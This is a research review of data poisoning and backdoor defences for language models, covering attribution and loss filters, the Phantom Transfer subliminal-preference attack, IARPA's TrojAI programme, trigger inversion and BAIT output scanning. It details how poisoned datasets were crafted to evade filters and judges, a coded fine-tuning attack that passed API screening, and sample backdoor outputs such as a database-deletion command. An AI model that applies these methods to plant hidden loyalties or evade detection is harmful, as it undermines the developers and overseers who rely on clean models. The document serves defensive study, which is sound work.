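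A fixed trigger can be much easier to trace. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a test with 5,000 instruction examples, 5% of which had the token "TY" at the start and an answer with altered sentiment. Given a prompt that set off the backdoor, gradient-based methods did poorly at finding the poisoned examples because they were so similar to the clean ones. The paper's own method, which uses the model's internal representations, identified the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision. But the investigator in this test already had a prompt containing the trigger, and could have searched the dataset for its unusual token.

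### Searching for a known kind of harm

Developers often have no bad output to trace but know what sort of behaviour to worry about. Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, hid 97 unsafe conversations among some 41,700 harmless ones, 127 of which showed the assistant properly refusing an unsafe request. Tracing from the model's harmful answers worked badly because most of the words in a long harmful answer are ordinary. The team instead used a moderation classifier, a model trained to recognise unsafe text, to pick out fewer than 200 candidates. After people checked these, the team ranked the whole dataset by how closely each example's gradient matched those of the confirmed cases.

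With Llama-3-8B, the top 100 examples in this ranking included about half of the unsafe conversations, slightly more than the best moderation classifier found. Removing them and retraining only reduced the number of unsafe test prompts the model complied with from 28 of 30 to 26. On a second collection of unsafe conversations, the method caught 86%, and the number of prompts the model complied with fell from 10 of 20 to 1. The test sets are small, but the contrast fits Souly and colleagues' pretraining results in suggesting that a filter that removes half of the poison may leave more than enough for an attack to succeed.

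A gradient filter can mistake safe examples for unsafe ones if they resemble each other. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared many attribution methods at finding fewer than 100 unsafe examples in a set of about 10,000. The metric was average precision, which is 1 if every unsafe example ranks above every safe one and would be about 0.01 here for a random ranking. With Llama-3.1-8B, LESS scored 0.63. When the researchers added examples in which the assistant refused unsafe requests, as developers deliberately do, its score fell to 0.37. A simpler method that compares internal representations fell from 0.99 to 0.59. The best moderation classifier scored 0.83 without the refusals and 0.82 with them.

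The attribution methods seem to respond strongly to the topic and style of a conversation, and less to whether the assistant did the right thing. The classifiers are better at this, but only for the kinds of harm they were built to detect, so they would not be expected to flag advice on an everyday topic such as kettles.

Kowal and colleagues tested filters for a named trait on four datasets that make a model broadly malicious through examples on a narrow subject, such as bad medical advice. Half of each dataset was harmful. Removing the examples with the most influence on a direction for "evil" in Qwen2.5-7B's activations reliably made the retrained model less malicious. The vector filter did nearly as well on medical advice and extreme opinions. It sometimes failed completely on mathematics problems with deliberate mistakes, because wrong answers do not look evil even though training on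 many of them can make a model malicious. This failure matters for poisoning because an attacker can choose examples whose content gives no hint of the behaviour they produce.

### Filtering by loss

The simplest filter uses each example's training loss. Earlier work on poisoned instruction tuning suggested that models learn their normal tasks faster than they learn the poison, so poisoned examples should keep a high loss for longer. A developer could train briefly, discard the examples with the highest loss and train again.

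Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025), in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, tested this against an attack that teaches a model to refuse harmless questions about a chosen group, such as men, lawyers or members of a political party. Each poisoned example pairs an ordinary question with a polite refusal. They fine-tuned Llama-7B for six epochs on 10,000 examples, 1% of them poisoned. Removing the half with the highest loss removed 48% of the poison. Deleting half at random would have removed about 50%, so the filter was useless and slightly raised the poison rate in the remaining data.

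Al Mamun and colleagues suggest that this happened because safety training had already taught the model how to refuse, and the poison only extended refusal to a new subject. A malicious link in a trivia answer is new to the model and produces a large loss, while "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" produces a small one. GradSentry ignores the overall size of the gradient, so a low loss would not by itself hide an example from it. But Zhao and colleagues' explanation of why poison scores high also depends on the example teaching the model something it does not already do, and they did not test GradSentry on refusals.

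### From thousands of examples to a billion

Computing requirements limit some of these methods more than others. GradSentry takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example with a 7-billion-parameter model on one H800, a data-centre GPU. Kowal and colleagues measured 57 milliseconds per example for the vector filter and 1.16 seconds for influence functions, not counting the time to estimate the inverse Hessian. In Jiao and colleagues' tests, EK-FAC did not scale to an 8-billion-parameter model.

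Filtering an instruction-tuning set of 10,000 examples would therefore take between a few minutes and a few hours. For a billion examples, GradSentry would need 5,600 to 13,900 GPU-hours, which a cluster of 1,000 GPUs could finish in 6 to 14 hours. Influence functions would take the same cluster about 13 days. Pretraining documents are much longer than trivia questions, so the real figures would be several times higher, but a large developer could still run the faster filters. GraCeFul may be impractical at this scale because the memory its clustering step needs can grow with the number of pairs of examples, and a billion examples form 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs.

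The other worry is false positives. As with the home-repair detector, a false positive rate of 1% means far too many flagged documents to read, though a developer can delete them all unread. A better filter, with a true positive rate of 99%, would give these figures for a corpus of a billion documents, 250 of them poisoned:

- poisoned documents flagged: 0.99 × 250 ≈ 248
- clean documents flagged: 0.01 × 999,999,750 ≈ 10,000,000

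Only about one in 40,000 flagged documents is poisoned, so on its own the filter is nearly useless for finding out who attacked and how. But deleting every flagged document leaves only two or three poisoned ones, and an attacker would need to plant 25,000 for 250 to survive.

A false positive rate like GradSentry's on WebQA would be worse, since the developer would lose up to a tenth of the corpus, but even that might be acceptable.

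So a filter for pretraining data can tolerate many false positives if its true positive rate stays high on attacks the developer has never seen. None of the tests above establishes that. Zhao and colleagues say that using their method on pretraining data needs further study, and their perfect detection rate comes from one target behaviour.

The 99% figure is also misleading if it is an average over attacks. The poisoned documents in a single attack usually resemble one another, so a filter is likely to catch nearly all of them or do little better than chance. A filter that removes every document in 99 kinds of attack and none in the hundredth has an average true positive rate of 99%, but an attacker who uses the hundredth kind gets all 250 documents through. GradSentry's code is public, so an attacker can test different kinds of poison against it before planting any.

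## Phantom Transfer, a poisoned dataset that filters did not clean

The filters described so far delete particular examples, which works only if the remaining ones are harmless. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) built instruction-tuning datasets where they are not. A model trained on one of these datasets tends to name Ronald Reagan as its favourite president, although the data never mentions him, and deleting the most suspicious examples barely helps. The team also questioned the trained models, so their results let us compare data-side and model-side defenses against the same attack.

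### Subliminal learning

The attack adapts subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output is unrelated to the trait. In the best-known example, from *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a model, the teacher, to love owls and had it produce sequences of numbers. They then trained a second copy of the model, the student, on the numbers alone, and it developed a preference for owls. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) reports that a general tendency to misbehave can pass through numbers in the same way.

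*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarises the theory behind this. If teacher and student share the same base weights, a small enough training step on any text the teacher writes, whatever its content, moves the student's weights toward the teacher's. The trait hardly transferred when Cloud and colleagues trained Qwen on data from GPT-4o, which belongs to a different model family. An attacker relying on this effect would therefore have to generate the data with the same base model that the victim later trains.

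Phantom Transfer avoids that restriction by using ordinary questions and answers instead of numbers. In an earlier post, *Subliminal Learning Across Models* (2025), the team acknowledged that the attack is not strictly subliminal, because answers to open-ended questions keep faint associations with the target.

### How the team made the data

Draganov and colleagues started with the 52,000 prompts in Alpaca, a public instruction-tuning dataset, and had a teacher model (Gemma-3-12B or GPT-4.1) answer them in as few words as possible. They gave the teacher a hidden instruction to love one of four targets (Catholicism, Stalin, Reagan or the United Kingdom) and to let this influence its answers.

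The team then deleted every answer that revealed the target. They first searched for about 100 telltale patterns per target, such as "Parliament" and "sterling" for the UK. Next, they told GPT-5.1-mini about the attack and the target, had it rate each remaining answer three times for favourable sentiment, and discarded any answer with a rating above zero. For a clean control, they had the same teacher answer the same prompts without the hidden instruction.

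The remaining data looks like a sensible dataset for teaching a model to be brief. In the pro-UK data, one example defines an API as "A software intermediary," and another correctly converts 15 degrees Celsius to 59 Fahrenheit. A reader could not tell from either example that the teacher model had a pro-UK bias.

Phantom Transfer fine-tuned four students on each dataset: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B. It then asked each student to name its favourite president, religion, leader or country, using about 50 variants of the question, and counted how often the student named the target. With Gemma as the teacher, the average attack success rate was 51%, compared with 0.25% after training on the clean control. With GPT-4.1 as the teacher, it was 37%. The students rarely named the target when asked for their least favourite, so in most cases the training had made them favour the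 target, not just mention it more often.

The attack's strength was hard to predict. GPT-4.1 failed to produce an effective pro-Stalin dataset, perhaps because its safety training kept it from adopting the role. Data from Gemma made Qwen3-14B name Reagan 96% of the time but Catholicism only 12%, while Gemma-4-12B named Reagan 6% of the time and Catholicism 38%. In a separate test with 30 public figures, the rate at which the largest student named the target rose by 38 to 54 percentage points for six figures, including Marie Curie and Nelson Mandela, and by less than 10 points for 19 others. None of the targets was as obscure as the shop in the copper kettle example.

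### What the filters flagged

The team tested two kinds of filter, each in a realistic version and an "oracle" version that was given far more information than a real defender would have. The first kind looked for unusually frequent words. Its realistic version compared the suspect data with the original Alpaca answers, and its oracle version compared the suspect data with the clean control. The second kind used GPT-5.1-mini as a judge. In the realistic version, the judge read up to 1,000 examples, described any suspicious themes and then checked every example for them. In the oracle version, the team told the judge how the attack worked, which target it promoted and what hints to look for.

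These filters work well on more conventional poison. In a public benchmark dataset with the trigger "BadMagick", both realistic versions caught 100% of the poisoned examples. The oracle judge also caught every poisoned example in two datasets that use seemingly harmless facts to change a model's character. Filtering by word counts caught every poisoned example in one of these datasets but none in the other, which was about Israeli dishes.

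On the Phantom Transfer data from Gemma, no filter flagged more than 6% of the examples:

| Filter | Share of poisoned examples flagged, across the four targets |
|---|---|
| Word frequency, realistic | 4.1–5.1% |
| Word frequency, oracle | 4.3–5.4% |
| Model judge, realistic | 0.1–1.2% |
| Model judge, oracle | 1.4–5.8% |

Even these low rates overstate what the filters detected. The realistic word filter flagged 3.6% of the clean control data and the realistic judge flagged 7.8%, so neither could tell poisoned answers from clean ones. The word filters mostly reacted to irrelevant features such as code formatting.

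The oracle judge found some real hints. In the pro-UK data it flagged "Tea. Rain." as two examples of a liquid, and the equation of a line written as y = mx + c, the usual British form. In the pro-Stalin data it flagged the password "Vostok77". But the attackers had already screened the data with the same model and similar instructions, so a low detection rate is unsurprising. A different or stronger judge might flag more, but a real attacker could screen the data in the same way before releasing it.

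### What survived the filters

A filter that misses most of the poison can still be useful if it removes the examples that make the attack work. The team tested this by training student models on the data each filter left behind. The attack success rate, averaged over the four targets and four students, was 56% after deleting a random tenth of the data, 53% after the realistic judge and 48% after the oracle judge, so the obvious hints contributed little to the attack.

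A further experiment supports this. The team pushed Gemma's activations toward a target while it answered, which produced text that openly praised God or firm leadership. In most cases, students trained on this unfiltered text named the target or something close to it less than 20% of the time. The team found this confusing, since open praise taught the preference less well than answers with almost no trace of it.

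The table shows attack success rates for GPT-4.1 Mini after each treatment of the data from Gemma. Each figure comes from one training run and about 50 questions, so differences of around 10 points may be due to chance.

| Treatment | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tenth deleted | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
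| SPECTRE | 56% | 82% | 57% | 36% |
| Oracle judge | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Oracle classifier | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |
| Paraphrasing | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |

Spectral signatures, activation clustering and SPECTRE failed on this dataset, but that is weak evidence about how well they work in general. Every example was poisoned, so there was no poisoned minority for them to find. The team also ran them on the output of a general-purpose sentence model instead of the activations of a network trained on the suspect data.

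The oracle classifier was a small language model trained on thousands of labelled examples from the clean control and each of the four poisoned datasets. No real defender would have these labelled examples. The classifier correctly identified the source of an answer 30% to 40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It was best at recognising the pro-Stalin answers. Deleting every answer it did not classify as clean stopped the pro-Stalin attack completely but made no difference to the UK attack.

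Paraphrasing was the most effective treatment overall. GPT-5.1-mini reworded every answer while keeping its meaning, which reduced the average success rate to 36%. The wording apparently carries part of the preference, but the content must carry much of it too, since paraphrasing does not change what an answer is about. Paraphrasing has also had mixed results against subliminal learning itself. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that traits still transferred in many configurations after the prompts were paraphrased, and that a modified training method suppressed them better.

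### Judging examples one at a time

Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) had already argued in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* that a defense cannot be sufficient if it judges each example separately. They studied customers who misuse a company's fine-tuning service. A model can usually phrase a harmless reply in several equally natural ways, and their attack trains it to convey forbidden information by choosing among these phrasings according to a secret code. Each training example pairs an acceptable request with a reply that the original model might well have given. OpenAI's screening did not stop the attack, and the fine-tuned GPT-4o correctly answered 98% of one set of forbidden multiple-choice questions.

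A filter that is given the code easily defeats this attack. When Draganov and colleagues rebuilt it with harmless questions and gave GPT-5 the code, GPT-5 flagged all 1,035 coded examples and none of the 1,035 ordinary ones. Phantom Transfer has no such code to give a filter. A follow-up post, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* (2026), says that the attack's creators did not know what the poison was. Their best guess is that different models learn the same faint associations between ways of writing and particular subjects during pretraining.

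A hypothetical calculation shows how a dataset can carry a preference that no single example reveals. Suppose some measurable feature of an answer, such as slight formality, follows a bell curve and averages 0.05 standard deviations higher in the poisoned data. A filter that flags the top 5% of clean answers would flag 5.5% of poisoned ones, so it would barely distinguish the two. But the average over 52,000 answers typically varies by chance by only 1/√52,000, or about 0.0044 standard deviations. A defender who knows what the average should be could easily detect a shift of 0.05, which is more than 11 times as large. Training also adds up small effects over the whole dataset, which is presumably why the student learns the preference.

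If this is right, a defender should be able to tell that the dataset is poisoned, and perhaps with what, without knowing which examples to delete. There is some evidence for this in the discussion under *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, where a reader gave Claude Opus 4.5 a description of the attack and 1,000 examples at once from each of five early versions of the data. Claude correctly named the UK and New York City as targets, guessed Russia when the target was Stalin, and missed Catholicism and Reagan. When the team had asked it about three of the datasets without explaining subliminal learning, it got one right.

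Simple statistics seem to do better. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) used text embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers that are similar when the texts have related meanings. Comparing the embeddings of whole datasets revealed which of a few known biases each one carried, and could also recover the topic of a bias from scratch. A clean baseline from the same teacher makes the comparison easier, but the paper also gives a way to estimate the signal when the attacker's model is unknown. If the comparison reveals that a dataset promotes Catholicism, a defender can refuse to train on it, though they still cannot clean it.

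People might also notice the pattern. Draganov and colleagues thought the examples looked harmless but did not test human readers. *Covert Influence Between Language Models* found that people detect hidden influence more easily in natural language than in numbers. A reader who looks for a common theme across several hundred answers has a better chance of noticing it than one who approves or rejects answers one by one. The theme would still be easy to miss among 52,000 answers if the reader didn't know what it was.

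### How much of the data has to be poisoned

Every example in the main datasets was poisoned, which is a far stronger attack than planting a few documents on the web. The team also mixed poisoned answers with clean ones and found that success depended on the share of answers that were poisoned. Training on 2,000 poisoned answers out of 5,000 worked as well as training on 4,000 out of 10,000. The backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted depended instead on the number of poisoned examples.

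A reader commenting on the follow-up post offered a plausible explanation. Souly and colleagues used a rare trigger that never appears in the clean data, so the model doesn't learn from that data to respond to it normally. Phantom Transfer shifts the model's general preferences, and every clean answer counteracts that shift. A triggered version of the attack, described below, still used 50% poison, and the team did not test whether it would work with much less.

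The attack's success also depended on how open-ended the prompts were. With 5,000 poisoned answers to the most open-ended prompts, the student named Catholicism more than half the time, compared with less than 20% for the same number of answers to moderately open-ended prompts. A request for a story leaves more room for the teacher's preference to appear in the answer than an arithmetic problem does.

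So the attack suits someone who supplies a whole dataset, such as a contractor or the uploader of a popular instruction-tuning set. A stranger posting comments on web pages could hardly use it on a pretraining corpus. Detection by averages also depends on the poison rate. In the calculation above, if only 1% of the answers were poisoned, the shift in the average would be about a tenth of the chance variation, too small for the defender to detect, but the attack should also be weak at that rate.

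It is also unclear whether the attack works with every training method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that subliminal learning results from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. Draganov and colleagues used LoRA for Gemma and OLMo, and OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

### Questioning the trained models

Since the filters failed, Phantom Transfer tried behavioural audits of the pro-Reagan models. One used Petri, an automated tool in which one model questions the model being tested and another grades the conversation. On a ten-point scale of how much attention a model needs, the four poisoned models scored 6.2 to 7.8 and an unpoisoned Gemma-3 scored 6.4. With instructions to look for favouritism, Petri gave the poisoned models 4.0 to 6.4 and the unpoisoned model 4.5, which still did not separate them reliably.

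A simpler audit did much better. The team asked each model four direct questions, including "What's your favorite thing?" and "Who or what is your loyalty towards?", and had GPT-5 judge whether anything seemed wrong. GPT-5 flagged the poisoned models in 100% of evaluations and the clean model in 30%.

The 30% false positive rate makes that result less useful, because a hub operator who audited 1,000 clean uploads would have to investigate about 300 of them. GPT-5 also often failed to identify what was wrong. Its explanations mentioned Reagan in 40% of the evaluations of GPT-4.1, 30% of those of Gemma, and none of those of the other two models. The control was always Gemma, so some of the gap for the other models may reflect differences between model families.

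A tester who asked about presidents would have found the preference at once, since the poisoned models named Reagan in 74% to 92% of their answers. The difficulty is knowing which subject to ask about. The experiment also provides only limited evidence of danger. The team is concerned about secret loyalties, meaning models that covertly serve someone's interests, but a model that calls Reagan its favourite president may not do anything on his behalf.

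For the triggered version, the team instructed Gemma to love Reagan while rewording the prompts and to love Catholicism while answering them. They filtered out visible references to both and mixed in an equal number of clean examples. Models trained on this data named Catholicism more often when a question mentioned Reagan. The backdoor survived both the oracle judge and paraphrasing, but it was imprecise, since mentioning the United States had a similar, weaker effect. The reverse pairing worked much worse.

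Direct questions did poorly against this backdoor, which is unsurprising because none of the four contained the trigger. GPT-5 flagged something suspicious in 80% of the evaluations of Gemma, 20% for GPT-4.1, 10% for GPT-4.1 Mini and none for OLMo-2, compared with 10% for the clean model. Its assessments never mentioned Reagan or Catholicism. Petri's scores again overlapped with those of the clean model.

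The plain attack left one other trace, a drop in scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The team recorded the drop but did not use it as a defense. GPT-4.1 Mini scored 56% after training on Gemma's clean answers and 23% to 36% after training on the poisoned ones. Gemma-3's score fell from 43% to between 9% and 27%. A developer with only the poisoned dataset could not make this comparison, but might still investigate such a low score. The drop was much smaller with GPT-4.1 as the teacher, and GPT-4.1's own score barely fell.

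### Tracing the source or replacing the answers

If neither the examples nor the model's behaviour reveals the attack, a developer could check where the data came from. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) recommends this after showing that a biased model can pass its traits to student models through faithful paraphrases. The students' preference for dolphins rose by 19 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins and by 18 when it contradicted the preference. Filtering by content therefore appears insufficient, but the paper suggests that tracking the data's origin and testing the model that generated it may still work.

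Testing the generating model would not have exposed Phantom Transfer, because the teachers were ordinary copies of Gemma and GPT-4.1. The bias came from an instruction that the attacker could leave out of any documentation, so an accurate label such as "answers by Gemma-3-12B" would not help. A useful record would have to include the full instructions and come from someone the developer trusts. Alternatively, the developer could run the named model on the same prompts and compare the two sets of answers as a whole. Embeddings looked promising for this comparison.

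Knowing that several datasets have the same source also helps. Egan and colleagues devised a method for finding an unknown trait when one teacher has generated data for several different tasks. The developer fine-tunes the same base model separately on each dataset and records how the weights change. The skills needed differ from task to task, so those parts of the change vary, while the teacher's trait should appear in much the same form every time. In their notation, Δ̄ is the average change and S measures how much the changes vary in each direction. The trait then lies approximately along

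S⁻¹ Δ̄,

which gives most weight to whatever is consistent across the datasets. Exaggerating the change in that direction makes the model bring up the trait in unrelated conversations, where a person can recognise it. This worked for animal preferences in Qwen2.5-7B, without telling the method what to look for. The teacher and student were the same base model, however, and the method has to be tried on traits that cross between families. A supplier who sells only one dataset would also escape it.

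The most direct remedy is to replace the answers. In the plain version of Phantom Transfer, the prompts are harmless and all the poison is in the answers, so a developer could keep the prompts and have a trusted model write new answers. The clean control is such a dataset, with the same prompts answered by a model without the hidden instruction, and students trained on it named the target 0.25% of the time. Paraphrasing works less well because the new answer still follows the old one. In the triggered version, the attacker also rewrote the prompts, but the new answers would no longer favour Catholicism, so the student should learn no behaviour for the prompts to trigger.

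Regenerating 52,000 short answers would be cheap. The team mentioned this option in their first post but said it is not always possible. It requires a model that the developer trusts and that can answer well enough. Developers often buy data, such as expert answers from contractors or recordings of a stronger model, because their own models cannot yet do the task. Replacing those answers would discard what they paid for.

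## The TrojAI programme and trigger inversion

A firm that buys a finished model cannot trace its training data or replace the answers in it. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, designed its TrojAI programme for such buyers. The programme began in 2020, and Reese and colleagues published its final report in January 2026. It did almost no work on finding poisoned examples, so its results show how well a defender can do with the model alone, but not whether access to the data would have helped.

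### Nineteen thousand test models

NIST, the US standards institute, ran the tests with several partners. For each round, the evaluators trained models on one type of task and planted backdoors, which the programme calls trojans, in about half of them. They published some of the models and kept the rest hidden. Research teams used the public models to develop a detector, then submitted software that estimated the probability that a given model was poisoned. NIST ran it on its own machines, cut off from the internet, so that nobody could study the hidden models by hand. It posted the scores on a public leaderboard. Because teams could submit about twice a day, they could gradually tune a detector to the test set, so the evaluators kept another set of models to check for this.

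The models in the first rounds classified images of traffic signs pasted onto street scenes, and a typical trigger was a small coloured polygon on the sign. Later rounds covered text classification, question answering, object detection, game-playing agents and malware detectors. Large language models came last, in 2024. In total, the evaluators built 19,264 models, the largest with 9 billion parameters.

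The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.

As the models grew larger, each round included fewer of them. A round on sentiment classification in March 2021 had 1,656 public models and 504 in its main test set. The first language-model round, in April 2024, had 12 of each. The organisers cut the number of public models partly because a real defender would rarely have hundreds of known examples to learn from. With only 12 models in the test set, even a perfect score in that round is fairly weak evidence.

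### Reconstructing a trigger from an image classifier

Trigger inversion searches for an input that activates a suspected backdoor. The best-known early version is Neural Cleanse, which Wang, Yao and colleagues published in 2019 for image classifiers. It relies on a backdoor reducing how much of an image has to change to get a particular classification. A small sticker is enough to make a backdoored model classify every traffic sign as a speed limit, whereas with a clean model someone would have to repaint a large part of each picture.

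For each class t, Neural Cleanse looks for a mask m, which sets how strongly to change each pixel, and a pattern Δ, which gives the new colours. Applied to an image x, they produce

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ.

The search adjusts m and Δ to minimise the following sum over a set of clean images:

average loss(f(x′), t) + λ|m|.

The first term is small when the model f puts the altered images in class t. The second is the total size of the mask, and λ sets the balance between the two. The model's output changes smoothly with the pixels, so gradient descent can improve the mask and pattern step by step.

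The defender repeats the search for every class and checks whether any mask is abnormally small. To do this, the defender measures how far each mask's size is from the median size, then divides that distance by 1.4826 times the median of all these distances. The constant makes the result comparable to a number of standard deviations. A class is suspicious if its mask is smaller than the median and its result is above 2.

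Suppose a classifier has seven classes, whose masks cover 15, 60, 70, 74, 80, 85 and 90 pixels. The median size is 74. The distances from it are 59, 14, 4, 0, 6, 11 and 16, and their median is 11. Multiplying that by 1.4826 gives about 16.3. The smallest mask scores 59/16.3, or 3.6, so the defender flags its class. The next smallest scores 0.9. The defender also gets an approximate picture of the trigger, which may help to work out what the attacker wanted.

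The TrojAI evaluators designed some triggers to violate the assumptions behind this method. Some triggers worked on only one class of image, so a search for a mask that converts every image could miss them. Searching every pair of source and target classes instead takes 380 searches for a model with 20 classes. Other triggers were colour filters over the whole picture, which no small mask can imitate.

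Researchers adapted trigger inversion in several ways. K-Arm, a method from one of the programme's teams, spends most of its time on the classes whose masks are shrinking fastest, which cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with earlier methods. UNICORN searches for a transformation of the image as well as a mask. *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* drops the mask and minimises the pixel changes directly. Attackers can also adapt. GRASP, an attack from the same programme, reshapes the model's response around the trigger so that gradients no longer lead the search to it.

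### Shortcuts that nobody planted

Clean models also contain shortcuts. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses natural trojans, and an attacker can exploit them much like a planted backdoor. They were one reason false positives were a problem throughout the programme. The evaluators tried to limit the problem by training their models to be accurate and hard to fool with small changes to an image, but they could not eliminate it.

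Ex-Ray, another of the programme's methods, tries to separate natural triggers from planted ones. It finds the smallest set of neurons whose activations, when swapped between images of two classes, also swap the model's predictions. If a face classifier distinguishes two people only by their noses, these are the neurons that respond to noses. When a scanner finds a trigger that makes the model classify images of one class as the other, Ex-Ray checks whether the trigger acts through largely the same neurons. If so, the trigger resembles a real feature of the target class and is probably natural. Adding this check to existing scanners improved their accuracy by 2% to 41%.

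The distinction matters most to a buyer who suspects a supplier of sabotage and needs to know whether someone planted the shortcut. If the buyer only wants a safe model, any shortcut is a concern, planted or not.

### Looking for traces in the weights

Weight analysis, the programme's other main approach, looks for backdoors in a model's weights without running the model. The defender summarises each layer's weights with simple statistics, such as the largest value, the average, the spread and the singular values. The defender then trains an ordinary classifier to detect backdoors from these statistics, using models known to be clean or poisoned. Once the classifier is trained, checking another model takes little compute.

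This worked very well on small models. One team's version reached an AUC of 0.99 on several sets of malware detectors and game-playing agents, and 0.95 on question-answering models, but only 0.75 on an object-detection round from February 2023. A second version, which applied logistic regression to individual weights, scored 0.97 on question answering but 0.52 on the same object-detection round. The best other detector in that round reached 0.93.

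The second version usually subtracts the weights of a reference model first. This helps when all the models come from the same base, because the difference is then mostly the effect of fine-tuning. Models trained from scratch are harder to compare because their neurons are in an arbitrary order, so neurons at the same position in two models can have quite different functions. On small handwritten-digit classifiers trained from scratch, the method scored 0.54. Sorting each layer's weights by value before the comparison raised the score to 0.87.

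Model size is a harder problem. When one team kept the dataset and trigger the same and varied the model, detection became less accurate as the models grew. The team attributes this to the spare capacity of large models, which allows a backdoor to consist of many tiny changes that look like ordinary variation. Larger models also have more weights to summarise, so the classifier needs more labelled examples to learn which weights matter, but the two language-model detection rounds provided only 12 and 11 public models. However, the team warns that the architectures it compared also differed in ways other than size.

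Even when weight analysis works, it gives the buyer only a probability. It doesn't reveal the trigger or the target behaviour, so the buyer has nothing to show the supplier. Trigger inversion needs much more computation but can provide this evidence, and Reese and colleagues judge it arguably the most successful approach in the programme, especially as models got larger.

### Why the search breaks down on language models

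Neural Cleanse can make a pixel slightly redder and check whether that makes the trigger more effective. Text can't be adjusted this way, because there is no token halfway between "kettle" and "pan". PICCOLO, a TrojAI method for text classifiers, therefore replaces each word with a list of probabilities over the whole vocabulary, which can be adjusted using gradients. The search may still settle on a mixture that corresponds to no real word. Trying every phrase is also impractical. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CSO-LLM* that a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows more than 3 quadrillion three-token triggers.

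A second difficulty with chatbots is that the defender does not know what output to search for. With a classifier, the defender has a short list of classes to try, but a chatbot's target behaviour could be any text. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 3 × 10³¹ possible seven-token outputs.

In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried to get around this by searching for the trigger and the output together. They adjusted a candidate trigger until different prompts all led to the same next token, added that token to the suspected output, and moved on to the next one. Each added token changed what the trigger had to achieve, and the search never converged. On a poisoned Llama-2-7B, four search algorithms finished with a loss of about 4.5, compared with 0.1 for the real trigger and output.

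### Reconstructing the output instead

BAIT, which Shen and colleagues developed after this failure, searches only for the output, not the trigger. Suppose an attacker has trained a model to answer any prompt containing the trigger with "Click this link for more information". The model learns to connect the trigger with that sentence, but it also learns the order of the words within it. If someone starts the model's answer to an ordinary prompt with "Click", the model may well produce the rest of the sentence without the trigger. A clean model would continue with text that fits the prompt, so its answers would differ from one prompt to the next.

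A little arithmetic shows why. Let ε be the poison rate, a the chance that a poisoned answer begins with certain words, and c the chance that a clean answer does. Among all training answers that begin this way, the poisoned share is

εa / (εa + (1 − ε)c).

Suppose 1% of the training examples are poisoned, and every poisoned answer begins with the same words, which also begin one in 100,000 clean answers. Then 99.9% of the answers with this opening are poisoned and continue with the attacker's text. The model rarely saw the opening without the trigger, so it had little reason to learn that the trigger was necessary. Shen and colleagues prove a more general version of this result under simplifying assumptions. For one typical set of values, each further token of the attacker's text has a probability of at least 0.78.

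The scan works as follows:

1. Take 20 ordinary prompts.
2. Choose one token from the vocabulary and put it at the start of the answer to every prompt.
3. Average the model's probabilities for the next token across the prompts.
4. If the average strongly favours one token, add that token to the answer. If it is spread over many tokens, give up on this opening. In between, try each of the five likeliest tokens and keep the one that makes the following token most predictable.
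5. Continue until the answer ends or reaches 20 tokens. Its score is the average probability of the tokens added.
6. Repeat this for every token in the vocabulary. If the highest score is above 0.9, flag the model.

Looking ahead in step 4 matters because 20 prompts give only rough averages. One poisoned model had the target output "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". A scan that always took the most likely token therefore produced text about looking for a web developer and missed the backdoor. But "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", while no token was nearly as likely after "We are".

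BAIT needs a model's next-token probabilities but not its weights, so an outside auditor can sometimes use it on a closed model. Shen and colleagues poisoned three OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service, which let them see only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. BAIT flagged all three models and recovered two of the target outputs exactly, including a command to delete a database.

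### BAIT's results and its cost

The main comparison covered 122 open models, about half of them poisoned. Most of the poisoned models had two triggers that worked only in combination, which would make trigger inversion harder but doesn't affect BAIT. BAIT's average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.64 for five adapted trigger-inversion methods. At a threshold of 0.9, BAIT missed one poisoned model and flagged one clean one. Further tests on larger models, closed models and other types of attack brought the total to 153 models.

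The table shows the results for models fine-tuned on Alpaca. Half of the smaller models and three in five of the larger ones were poisoned.

| Model | Models tested | AUC | Average time per scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 20 | 1.00 | 5 minutes |
| Mistral-7B | 20 | 1.00 | 6 minutes |
| Llama-3-8B | 20 | 1.00 | 17 minutes |
| Gemma-7B | 20 | 0.95 | 40 minutes |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 5 | 1.00 | 53 minutes |
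| Llama-2-70B | 5 | 1.00 | 54 minutes |
| Llama-3-70B | 5 | 1.00 | 77 minutes |
| Gemma-2-27B | 5 | 1.00 | 95 minutes |

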